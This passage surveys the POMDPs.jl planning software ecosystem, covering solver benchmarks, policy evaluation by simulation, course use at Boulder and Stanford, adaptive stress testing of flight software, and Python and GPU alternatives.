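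Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested this on five problems, with one second of computation per step. In Light Dark, an agent on a line must stop at the origin, but it can read its position accurately only near a light at 10, so it should go to the light first. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can locate its target with active sonar, which also alerts the target. Van Der Pol Tag is a chase in which taking an accurate reading deducts 5 points. In Multilane, the agent must make a series of motorway lane changes among drivers whose habits are hidden. The scores for the first three problems are averages over 1,000 simulations.

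| Solver | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Van Der Pol Tag | Multilane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 29.3 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
| POMCP with progressive widening | −7.3 | 28.3 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | – | 36.0 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | – | – |
| POMCP with rounded-off observations | 61.1 | 28.0 | 14.7 | – |

PFT-DPW, the paper's other new algorithm, runs a small particle filter at every branch. In the first two columns, POMCP with progressive widening and DESPOT score about the same as QMDP, as the theory predicts. In Multilane, the car learns about other drivers just by watching them, so detailed beliefs matter less, and DESPOT scored highest. DESPOT also scored highest on the fifth problem, Laser Tag, which has discrete observations. Rounding off the observations beat every other method in Light Dark, where an observation is one number,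 but did not help in Sub Hunt, where an observation is eight numbers.

These results explain why POMCPOW exists, but they are too old to be a basis for choosing a solver now. Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019), in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, later proved that a simplified algorithm with the same weighting gets arbitrarily close to the optimum, given enough computation. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) introduced a successor, VOMCPOW, that consistently outscored POMCPOW in simulations with continuous actions. According to the POMDPs.jl README, POMCPOW will probably do badly when an action consists of several continuous numbers.

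### Testing a policy by simulation

The README's Tiger example runs QMDP's policy once, for ten steps, and prints the total reward. This is enough to check that the code works, but it's a poor measure of the policy. In ten steps, the two-growl rule can score at most 23. The far worse rule of opening after one growl avoids the tiger in 44% of ten-step runs, and scores 45 in each of them.

A proper test averages the discounted totals from many episodes. The uncertainty of the average is its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the totals divided by the square root of the number of episodes. For the two-growl rule, the standard deviation is about 30. A hundred episodes give a standard error of about 3, which is too large to reliably distinguish a value of 19.4 from one of 16.3. Two thousand episodes reduce it to about 0.7, which is small enough to distinguish them.

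```julia
using Statistics, Random

function evaluate(m, policy; n=2000)
    totals = [simulate(RolloutSimulator(rng=MersenneTwister(i), max_steps=200),
                       m, policy) for i in 1:n]
    return mean(totals), std(totals) / sqrt(n)
end

evaluate(tiger, policy)                # about 19.4 and 0.7
evaluate(tiger, RandomPolicy(tiger))   # average about -607
```

An average also needs a baseline for comparison. The best one is usually the simple rule people would follow without a solver. Random actions are a weak baseline in Tiger because they lose about 607 points, while listening forever loses only 20 and never playing loses nothing.

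Eddy and colleagues tested solvers on the problem of when a project manager should announce a new completion date, given that estimates are noisy and every change can cause further delay. They compared QMDP and SARSOP with two simple rules, announcing the latest estimate and announcing the most likely date. They ran 1,000 simulations for each policy and problem size, and gave every policy the same sequences of estimates so that none had an easier set of projects. QMDP and SARSOP earned similar rewards, and both beat the simple rules at all four sizes, the largest of which had 135,252 states. QMDP doesn't account for the value of gathering information, but this probably did no harm here because new estimates arrive whatever the manager announces. Eddy and colleagues used simulated projects because they found no suitable public data.

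The belief updater can also ruin a test. A particle filter collapses when none of its sampled states could have produced the latest observation, because every state then gets a weight of zero. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues ran into this problem in *Missingness-MDPs* (May 2026), which studies decisions in which parts of the state, such as a patient's heart rate, are sometimes missing from the observations. They planned mainly with SARSOP and used BasicPOMCP.jl for comparison, averaging its results over 2,000 episodes. BasicPOMCP.jl leaves belief updates to a separate component, and whenever its belief collapsed, they had to supply the true belief. POMCP still did much worse than SARSOP.

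A robot in the field can't be given the true belief, so POMCP's average overstates what this set-up could do alone. But the comparison may also understate how well a tuned POMCP would do, because Wendland and colleagues used the default exploration constant, c = 1, with random play at the end of each branch. Sunberg and Kochenderfer needed values of c between 17 and 110 for POMCPOW, and found that c seemed to affect performance more than any other setting. Anyone with a problem of this size, under 2,000 states, and known probabilities can avoid the collapse by using the exact `DiscreteUpdater`. For larger problems, it helps to use more particles and to add random ones after a surprising observation.

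Simulating more episodes won't reveal that the model is wrong, because the simulator uses the same model as the solver. If the player actually hears correctly only 70% of the time, the two-growl rule is worth about −46. It therefore helps to simulate the policy on altered versions of the problem while the updater keeps the original numbers.

### Reliability ratings and two packages from 2025

The README rates each solver's reliability with up to five stars and calls the rating subjective. Five stars mean that the package "reliably computes" a solution for every problem, and two mean that nobody has used it recently and its condition is unknown. In the July 2024 copy, QMDP has five stars; SARSOP, NativeSARSOP, BasicPOMCP, ARDESPOT and AdaOPS have four; POMCPOW and ParticleFilterTrees have three; and MCVI has two. The stars rate the software, not the quality of its policies. QMDP has five stars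 even though the README labels it "suboptimal", and its rating would be the same even if its policy waited forever in front of the two doors.

Two newer packages are missing from that copy. POMCGraphSearch.jl implements POMCGS, an algorithm by You and colleagues that uses POMCP's kind of simulation to compute a complete policy in advance. It merges points in the search tree that have nearly the same belief. In Tiger, growls from opposite sides cancel out, so that branch can lead back to the start. The endless tree of growls then becomes a graph of five points: the start, one growl ahead on either side, and the two doors. A device can follow such a graph with almost no computation, and a person can inspect it beforehand. For continuous observations, the algorithm sorts similar readings into a fixed number of groups.

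You and colleagues gave the offline solvers between one and six hours per problem and the online solvers three seconds per step.

| Problem | POMCGS | Best other offline solver | Best online solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 12,544 states | 21.13 ± 1.09 | SARSOP, 21.45 ± 0.08 | DESPOT, 21.08 ± 0.21 |
| RockSample, 247,808 states | 19.24 ± 1.31 | SARSOP, 21.56 ± 0.12 | DESPOT, 20.55 ± 0.26 |
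| RockSample, 7.4 million states | 16.28 ± 1.44 | MCVI, 13.70 ± 0.96 | DESPOT, 18.32 ± 0.29 |
| Light Dark (different scoring) | 3.74 ± 0.06 | MCVI, 2.94 ± 0.15 | AdaOPS, 3.76 ± 0.10 |
| Laser Tag | −19.42 ± 0.15 | – | AdaOPS, −8.82 ± 0.21 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Yang You and colleagues call the results on the two smaller RockSample problems near-optimal, but that is hard to confirm with only ten runs of POMCGS per problem. On the middle-sized problem, POMCGS trails SARSOP by 2.3 points, a little under two standard errors. Its advantage is on problems that SARSOP can't load. POMCGS failed on Laser Tag, where each observation consists of eight distances and useful groups of observations are hard to find. UKAEA's release page, *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, describes the package as one of the recommended solvers in the POMDPs.jl ecosystem.

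*CompressedBeliefMDPs.jl* (Bhamidipaty and Kochenderfer, 2025) instead handles large problems by compressing beliefs. A belief about a robot's position in a building divided into 10,000 cells consists of 10,000 probabilities, but in practice most beliefs are concentrated in one or two patches of cells and could be described with a few numbers. The package collects sample beliefs, fits a compressor to them, builds an MDP whose states are the compressed beliefs, and passes it to an ordinary MDP solver. Users can choose among seven compressors, from linear principal component analysis to neural networks. By default, if two beliefs compress to the same point, the package keeps the first and uses it for both.

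The choice of compressor matters. Roy, Gordon and Thrun, who introduced the method in *Finding Approximate POMDP solutions Through Belief Compression* (2005), found that linear compression would not scale to the problems they cared about. According to the CompressedBeliefMDPs.jl documentation, some compressors may fail on large POMDPs, which are the problems the package is for. Bhamidipaty and Kochenderfer report no performance measurements, so a user has to compare the package's policies with those of an established solver, starting on a version of the problem small enough for SARSOP.

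## Who uses the software in teaching and research

### Courses with POMDPs.jl and courses with only Julia

The course most closely tied to POMDPs.jl is Decision Making under Uncertainty at the University of Colorado Boulder. In the conference talk *POMDPs.jl and Interactive Assignments in Julia*, Sunberg presents the course as an example of the teaching that the package makes possible. Every assignment includes an open-ended challenge in which students write an algorithm in Julia and a program grades it.

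In one challenge, students write a Monte Carlo tree search with a time limit of 100 milliseconds. The search improves with the number of futures it can simulate. It can run 10,000 simulations in that time if each takes 10 microseconds, but only 100 if careless code makes each take a millisecond. In another challenge, students program DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

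The homework code comes as a Julia package, which also submits students' work to Gradescope, an online grading service. Because Julia packages normally consist of readable source code, the staff scramble the files they want to keep from students into what look like long lists of numbers. According to CU-ADCL's *DMUStudent.jl*, students may read and use everything else.

At Stanford, Kochenderfer teaches a course of the same name, AA228, which has a public set of Julia notebooks, Stanford University's *aa228-notebook*. POMDPs.jl is optional reading there. The textbook, which doesn't use the package, serves as the class notes. Stanford University's *Notes* page for the course also points students to videos and Pluto notebooks about POMDPs.jl that Moss, a former teaching assistant, made for the website Julia Academy. Pluto notebooks are documents of text and Julia code that recalculate their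 results whenever the reader changes a value.

A newer Stanford course, AA228V, teaches students to check that a safety-critical system works as intended. They learn to search for failures, estimate their probability, and calculate which states a system can reach. The course requires Julia for its programming projects, according to its *Julia* page. Moss's JuliaCon abstract describes four assignments in Pluto. As at Boulder, the staff hide part of the code. Students can test their work on their own computers before submitting it to Gradescope, which grades it automatically and runs leaderboards. The final project, worth 35% of the grade, can use any programming language, according to Stanford University's *Final Project* page.

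AA228V seems to use Julia without POMDPs.jl. Its lectures rely on the course's own package, according to Stanford University's *Stanford AA228V/CS238V Lecture Notebooks*. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a talk on methods from the course textbook, names four Julia packages but not POMDPs.jl. Two other Stanford courses use Julia in a similar way. AA222, on design optimisation, offers tutorials in Julia and Python, as Stanford University's *Project 0* shows, and AA120Q has Pluto assignments on simulated collision avoidance, according to ecosyste.ms.

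### Finding failures in a flight computer

The best-documented industrial use of POMDPs.jl is adaptive stress testing, in which the solver works against the system that engineers want to test. The solver's actions are disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and its reward is highest when the system fails in a plausible way.

In the standard version, the solver receives log p at each step, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the run ends without a failure, the solver also loses points according to how far the system was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failure has the highest total. For example, a failure that needs two disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 scores log 0.02, or −3.9, which is higher than the −6.9 for a failure that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001.

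Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied the method to a commercial flight management system that GE Aviation was developing. The system's trajectory predictor takes a list of waypoints and the winds along the route and calculates a path of straight lines and turns for the autopilot to follow. The team counted a failure when the stated length of a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

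The solver chose up to 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the wind at each. Because the predictor needs a complete route, the team gave the reward only at the end of a run. They multiplied it by 100 if the run contained a failure, so that the search would return to severe failures. They compared the method with three others, each with 5,000 runs of the predictor.

| Method | Failures | First failure |
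|---|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | – |
| Random waypoints | 5 | run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | run 61 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts the random sampling towards the runs that came closest to failing.

Some of the 4,394 failures share a fault, because once the search finds a failure, it tries small variations to make it more probable. Many involved the same waypoint twice in a row. Others were less obvious, including one in which two waypoints 486 feet apart produced a turn that continued about 3 nautical miles past its proper end. On the routes from the database, the largest error works out to about two inches. The predictor was therefore weak on unusual routes, and the random sampling that defined "plausible" made such routes more common than they are in the database. The team gave the failures to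 GE's engineers. Judging how much the failures would matter in flight would require simulating the whole flight management system.

The team wrote the test as an MDP in a new package, POMDPStressTesting.jl, which follows the POMDPs.jl interface, so they could use the existing tree search package, MCTS.jl. They had to modify MCTS.jl to handle rewards that arrive only at the end, and they merged these changes into the public version. The system under test doesn't have to be in Julia, because the user's functions can call C++, Python or MATLAB code, or run a program from the command line.

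Moss had contributed to a Python toolbox for the same method before writing POMDPStressTesting.jl, but wanted better performance and access to the POMDPs.jl solvers (Moss, 2021). The article gives no timings comparing the two.

### Comparing two collision avoidance systems

The Julia package AdaptiveStressTesting.jl predates the connection to POMDPs.jl. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it to look for encounters in which a prototype of ACAS X would fail and its predecessor TCAS would not. They ran two copies of a simulator with the same random seeds, one for each system, and rewarded the solver for a near mid-air collision in the ACAS X copy but not in the TCAS copy. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

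They searched 2,700 encounters, using three hours of processor time for each, and kept the 10 highest-scoring paths from each search. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near mid-air collision, and all of them came from 10 encounters. Many involved an aircraft that was turning while it climbed or descended very fast. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before alerting the pilot, which avoids unnecessary alarms but leaves less time to react in such cases.

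Lee and colleagues still consider ACAS X much safer overall. Their search couldn't test this, because they looked only for cases in which ACAS X did worse. The search is useful to the designers because it shows what kind of encounter the later alerts make more dangerous.

### Deciding when to announce a delay

Outside aviation, Eddy and colleagues recently studied project deadlines using QMDP and SARSOP in Julia 1.11.6. They published the code through the laboratory but don't name POMDPs.jl in the paper.

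One simulated software project had a true completion time of 22 weeks at the start. A manager who announced the latest estimate every week finished after 52 weeks, and one who always announced the most likely date finished after 36. The QMDP and SARSOP policies kept the announced date nearly the same until the end, which avoided most of the disruption.

The size of this effect depends on the assumed delay from changing the announced date. In the model, each change has a 40% chance of delaying the project by one week and a 10% chance of delaying it by three, an average of 0.7 weeks. Eddy and colleagues describe these numbers as notional. A manager whose team barely notices a new date would gain much less from the policy.

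### Users outside Stanford

POMCGraphSearch.jl is the clearest example of another institution building on POMDPs.jl. Oxford Robotics Institute's *POMCGS Algorithm Released* announced the solver, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the public body for fusion research, has a page for the software by You and colleagues. The page lists POMDPs.jl as a dependency and robotics and AI researchers as the intended users. Both announcements describe a research tool, and neither mentions a robot or plant that runs on it.

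Wendland and colleagues, who work at universities in Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and the United States, used BasicPOMCP.jl only for comparison. Researchers often use such packages this way because a standard implementation saves them from writing a competing algorithm from scratch.

GE has the best-documented connection to the software of any company. The flight management study had six authors, four of whom worked at Stanford, NASA or GE's research arm. GE's engineers received the results, and Moss wrote in 2021 that the work was helping to find problems during development. This confirms use on one product at one time, but doesn't show that GE adopted the package more widely.

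NASA lists a related Julia package, AdaStress.jl, in its software engineering handbook and names the Ames Research Center as its user. AdaStress.jl also performs adaptive stress testing, but according to its documentation on JuliaHub, users should build their simulations on the package's own types. The listing is evidence that a government agency uses Julia for safety testing, but not that it uses POMDPs.jl.

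### Stars and citations

In May 2026, POMDPs.jl had 759 stars and 106 forks on GitHub, according to Good First Issue's *JuliaPOMDP/POMDPs.jl*. The last change to the code was on 10 May. A star is a user's bookmark, and a fork is a personal copy of the code. Neither count shows how many people use the package, since people can star it without installing it and companies can use it without leaving a trace on GitHub.

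Star counts can be a misleading measure of use. Good First Issue's *sisl repositories* lists 148 stars for the laboratory's AA228 notebooks and 16 for its POMDPStressTesting.jl package, although only the package has a documented industrial use. The date of the last change is more useful to a prospective user. POMDPStressTesting.jl was last changed in February 2024, so anyone adopting it would first need to check that it still runs with current versions of Julia and POMDPs.jl.

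Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. Papers that present a rival package cite POMDPs.jl to explain why researchers need something else. Eddy and colleagues used Julia and two solvers that JuliaPOMDP provides but didn't cite the 2017 paper, so if their code uses POMDPs.jl, a citation count misses it. Counting the packages and published code that list POMDPs.jl as a dependency would give a better estimate, though it would still miss private use.

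### The language barrier and the Python alternatives

The most common objection to POMDPs.jl is that it requires Julia. Zheng and Tellex (2020), in *pomdp_py*, called the package promising but wrote that Julia had yet to gain wide recognition and created a language barrier for many researchers. They offered no survey or user study, so their complaint is about as well supported as the one Egorov and colleagues made about C++. It is still plausible, because a robotics group that works in Python has to train new members in a second language, and fewer people can help when something breaks.

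Zheng and Tellex's own library, pomdp_py, is written in Python, with the slower parts in Cython, a variant of Python that compiles to C. Its main attraction is that it works easily with the Robot Operating System (ROS), the framework many research robots use to exchange sensor readings and commands. Zheng and Tellex used it on a robot that raised and lowered its torso to look for objects, with three seconds of planning per step. The library also lets the agent plan with a different model from the one that runs the simulated world, so researchers can study what happens when the agent's model is wrong.

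The library's drawback in 2020 was its limited choice of solvers. It had POMCP, the closely related PO-UCT, and a basic exact method suitable only for very small problems. Zheng and Tellex themselves asked for bridges to other libraries to give users access to existing solvers. The quickpomdps package is such a bridge but only partly answers their objection, because its users still need a Julia installation and may have to read Julia error messages.

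*POMDPPlanners* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) introduces a newer Python package and compares it with five others. Its table lists AI-Toolbox, MADP, POMDPy and pomdp_py as lacking all six features it covers.

| Feature | POMDPs.jl | POMDPPlanners | The four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous spaces | yes | yes | no |
| Planners from after 2018 | yes, in separate packages | yes | no |
| Automatic tuning of settings | no | yes | no |
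| Test problems with safety measures | no | yes | no |
| Parallel simulation | yes | yes | no |
| Stored results | no | yes | no |

Pariente and Indelman chose which features to compare, and the package that has all of them is their own. At least one entry in their comparison is also doubtful. They mark pomdp_py as unable to handle continuous spaces, but Zheng and Tellex say it can and give a continuous version of the Light Dark problem as an example.

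The table also has no row for offline solvers. Pariente and Indelman list only online planners for their package, so a user with a small, fully specified problem would not find SARSOP or QMDP in it. They also do not measure whether their versions of the planners run faster or score higher than the Julia versions.

POMDPPlanners has some convenient features that POMDPs.jl lacks. The performance of algorithms such as POMCPOW depends heavily on their settings, and POMDPPlanners can search for good ones before a comparison begins. It identifies each simulation by its exact settings and random seed, so an interrupted study can resume without repeating finished runs. Besides the average reward, it reports the average over the worst outcomes, which matters if a rare crash is much worse than a slow journey. POMDPs.jl users can do all of this, but they have to write the code or find other packages.

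### Planners that run on graphics processors

Speed is another reason to look beyond POMDPs.jl. A graphics processor (GPU) can perform the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once, but tree search is hard to divide this way. POMCP chooses each action using the averages and visit counts from all previous simulations. If 50,000 simulations started together with the same counts, they would all choose the same action.

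VOPP, the Vectorized Online POMDP Planner, avoids this by choosing actions at random. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, give each action a a preference Ψ(b, a) at each belief b, and choose it with a probability proportional to exp(ηΨ(b, a)). The number η controls how strongly the planner favours the better actions. With η = 2, the value they used, and two actions with preferences of 1 and 2, about 6,000 of 50,000 simulations would try the first and 44,000 the second. The value of the belief follows directly from a formula:

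V(b) = (1/η) log Σₐ exp(ηΨ(b, a))

In the example, this gives 2.06, close to the preference for the better action. The planner advances all the simulations together by one step, adds any new beliefs to the tree, and repeats this down to a set depth. It then updates the preferences level by level, from the bottom of the tree to the top.

Hoerger and colleagues tested VOPP on a laptop with a version of RockSample in which two robots share a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks. Together the robots have 625 possible actions. The columns give the average discounted reward over 200 runs for different planning times per step.

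| Planner | Runs on | 0.01 s | 0.05 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | GPU | 31.1 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT | GPU and ordinary processor | 14.3 | 19.2 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | Ordinary processor | 10.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | Ordinary processor | −588.3 | −9.7 | 6.7 |

Hoerger and colleagues claim that VOPP is at least 20 times more efficient than HyP-DESPOT, an earlier parallel planner, because it scored about as well in 0.05 seconds as HyP-DESPOT did in one second. They also claim that VOPP beats planners that run on ordinary processors while using a thousandth of their planning time. The evidence for this is strong for POMCP but weaker for DESPOT. DESPOT averaged 27.9 with ten seconds per step, and VOPP averaged 31.1 with 0.01 seconds. But DESPOT's average comes from 20 runs and has a margin of error of 4.8, so the difference could be chance.

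None of these results compares VOPP with a JuliaPOMDP package. Hoerger and colleagues did not run JuliaPOMDP's versions of POMCP or DESPOT, and they did not test POMCPOW or AdaOPS at all. Their results suggest that a GPU planner would have a large advantage on problems with hundreds of actions and little time to decide, but they don't show how large it would be over the best Julia solver.

VOPP also takes more work to use. The problem definition has to process tens of thousands of states in one call, which usually means rewriting a simulator in PyTorch, the Python library VOPP runs on. If actions or observations are continuous, the user must choose in advance a fixed set of samples to represent them. Simulators with many "if" conditions benefit less. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) explains that when neighbouring calculations on a GPU take different branches, the processor has to work through the branches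 one after another. Traffic simulations are a typical example, since one driver may brake while another changes lanes.

A neural network trained to imitate the simulator is easier to run on a GPU because it already processes inputs in large batches. *VOiLA* (2026) combines such networks with planning like VOPP's.
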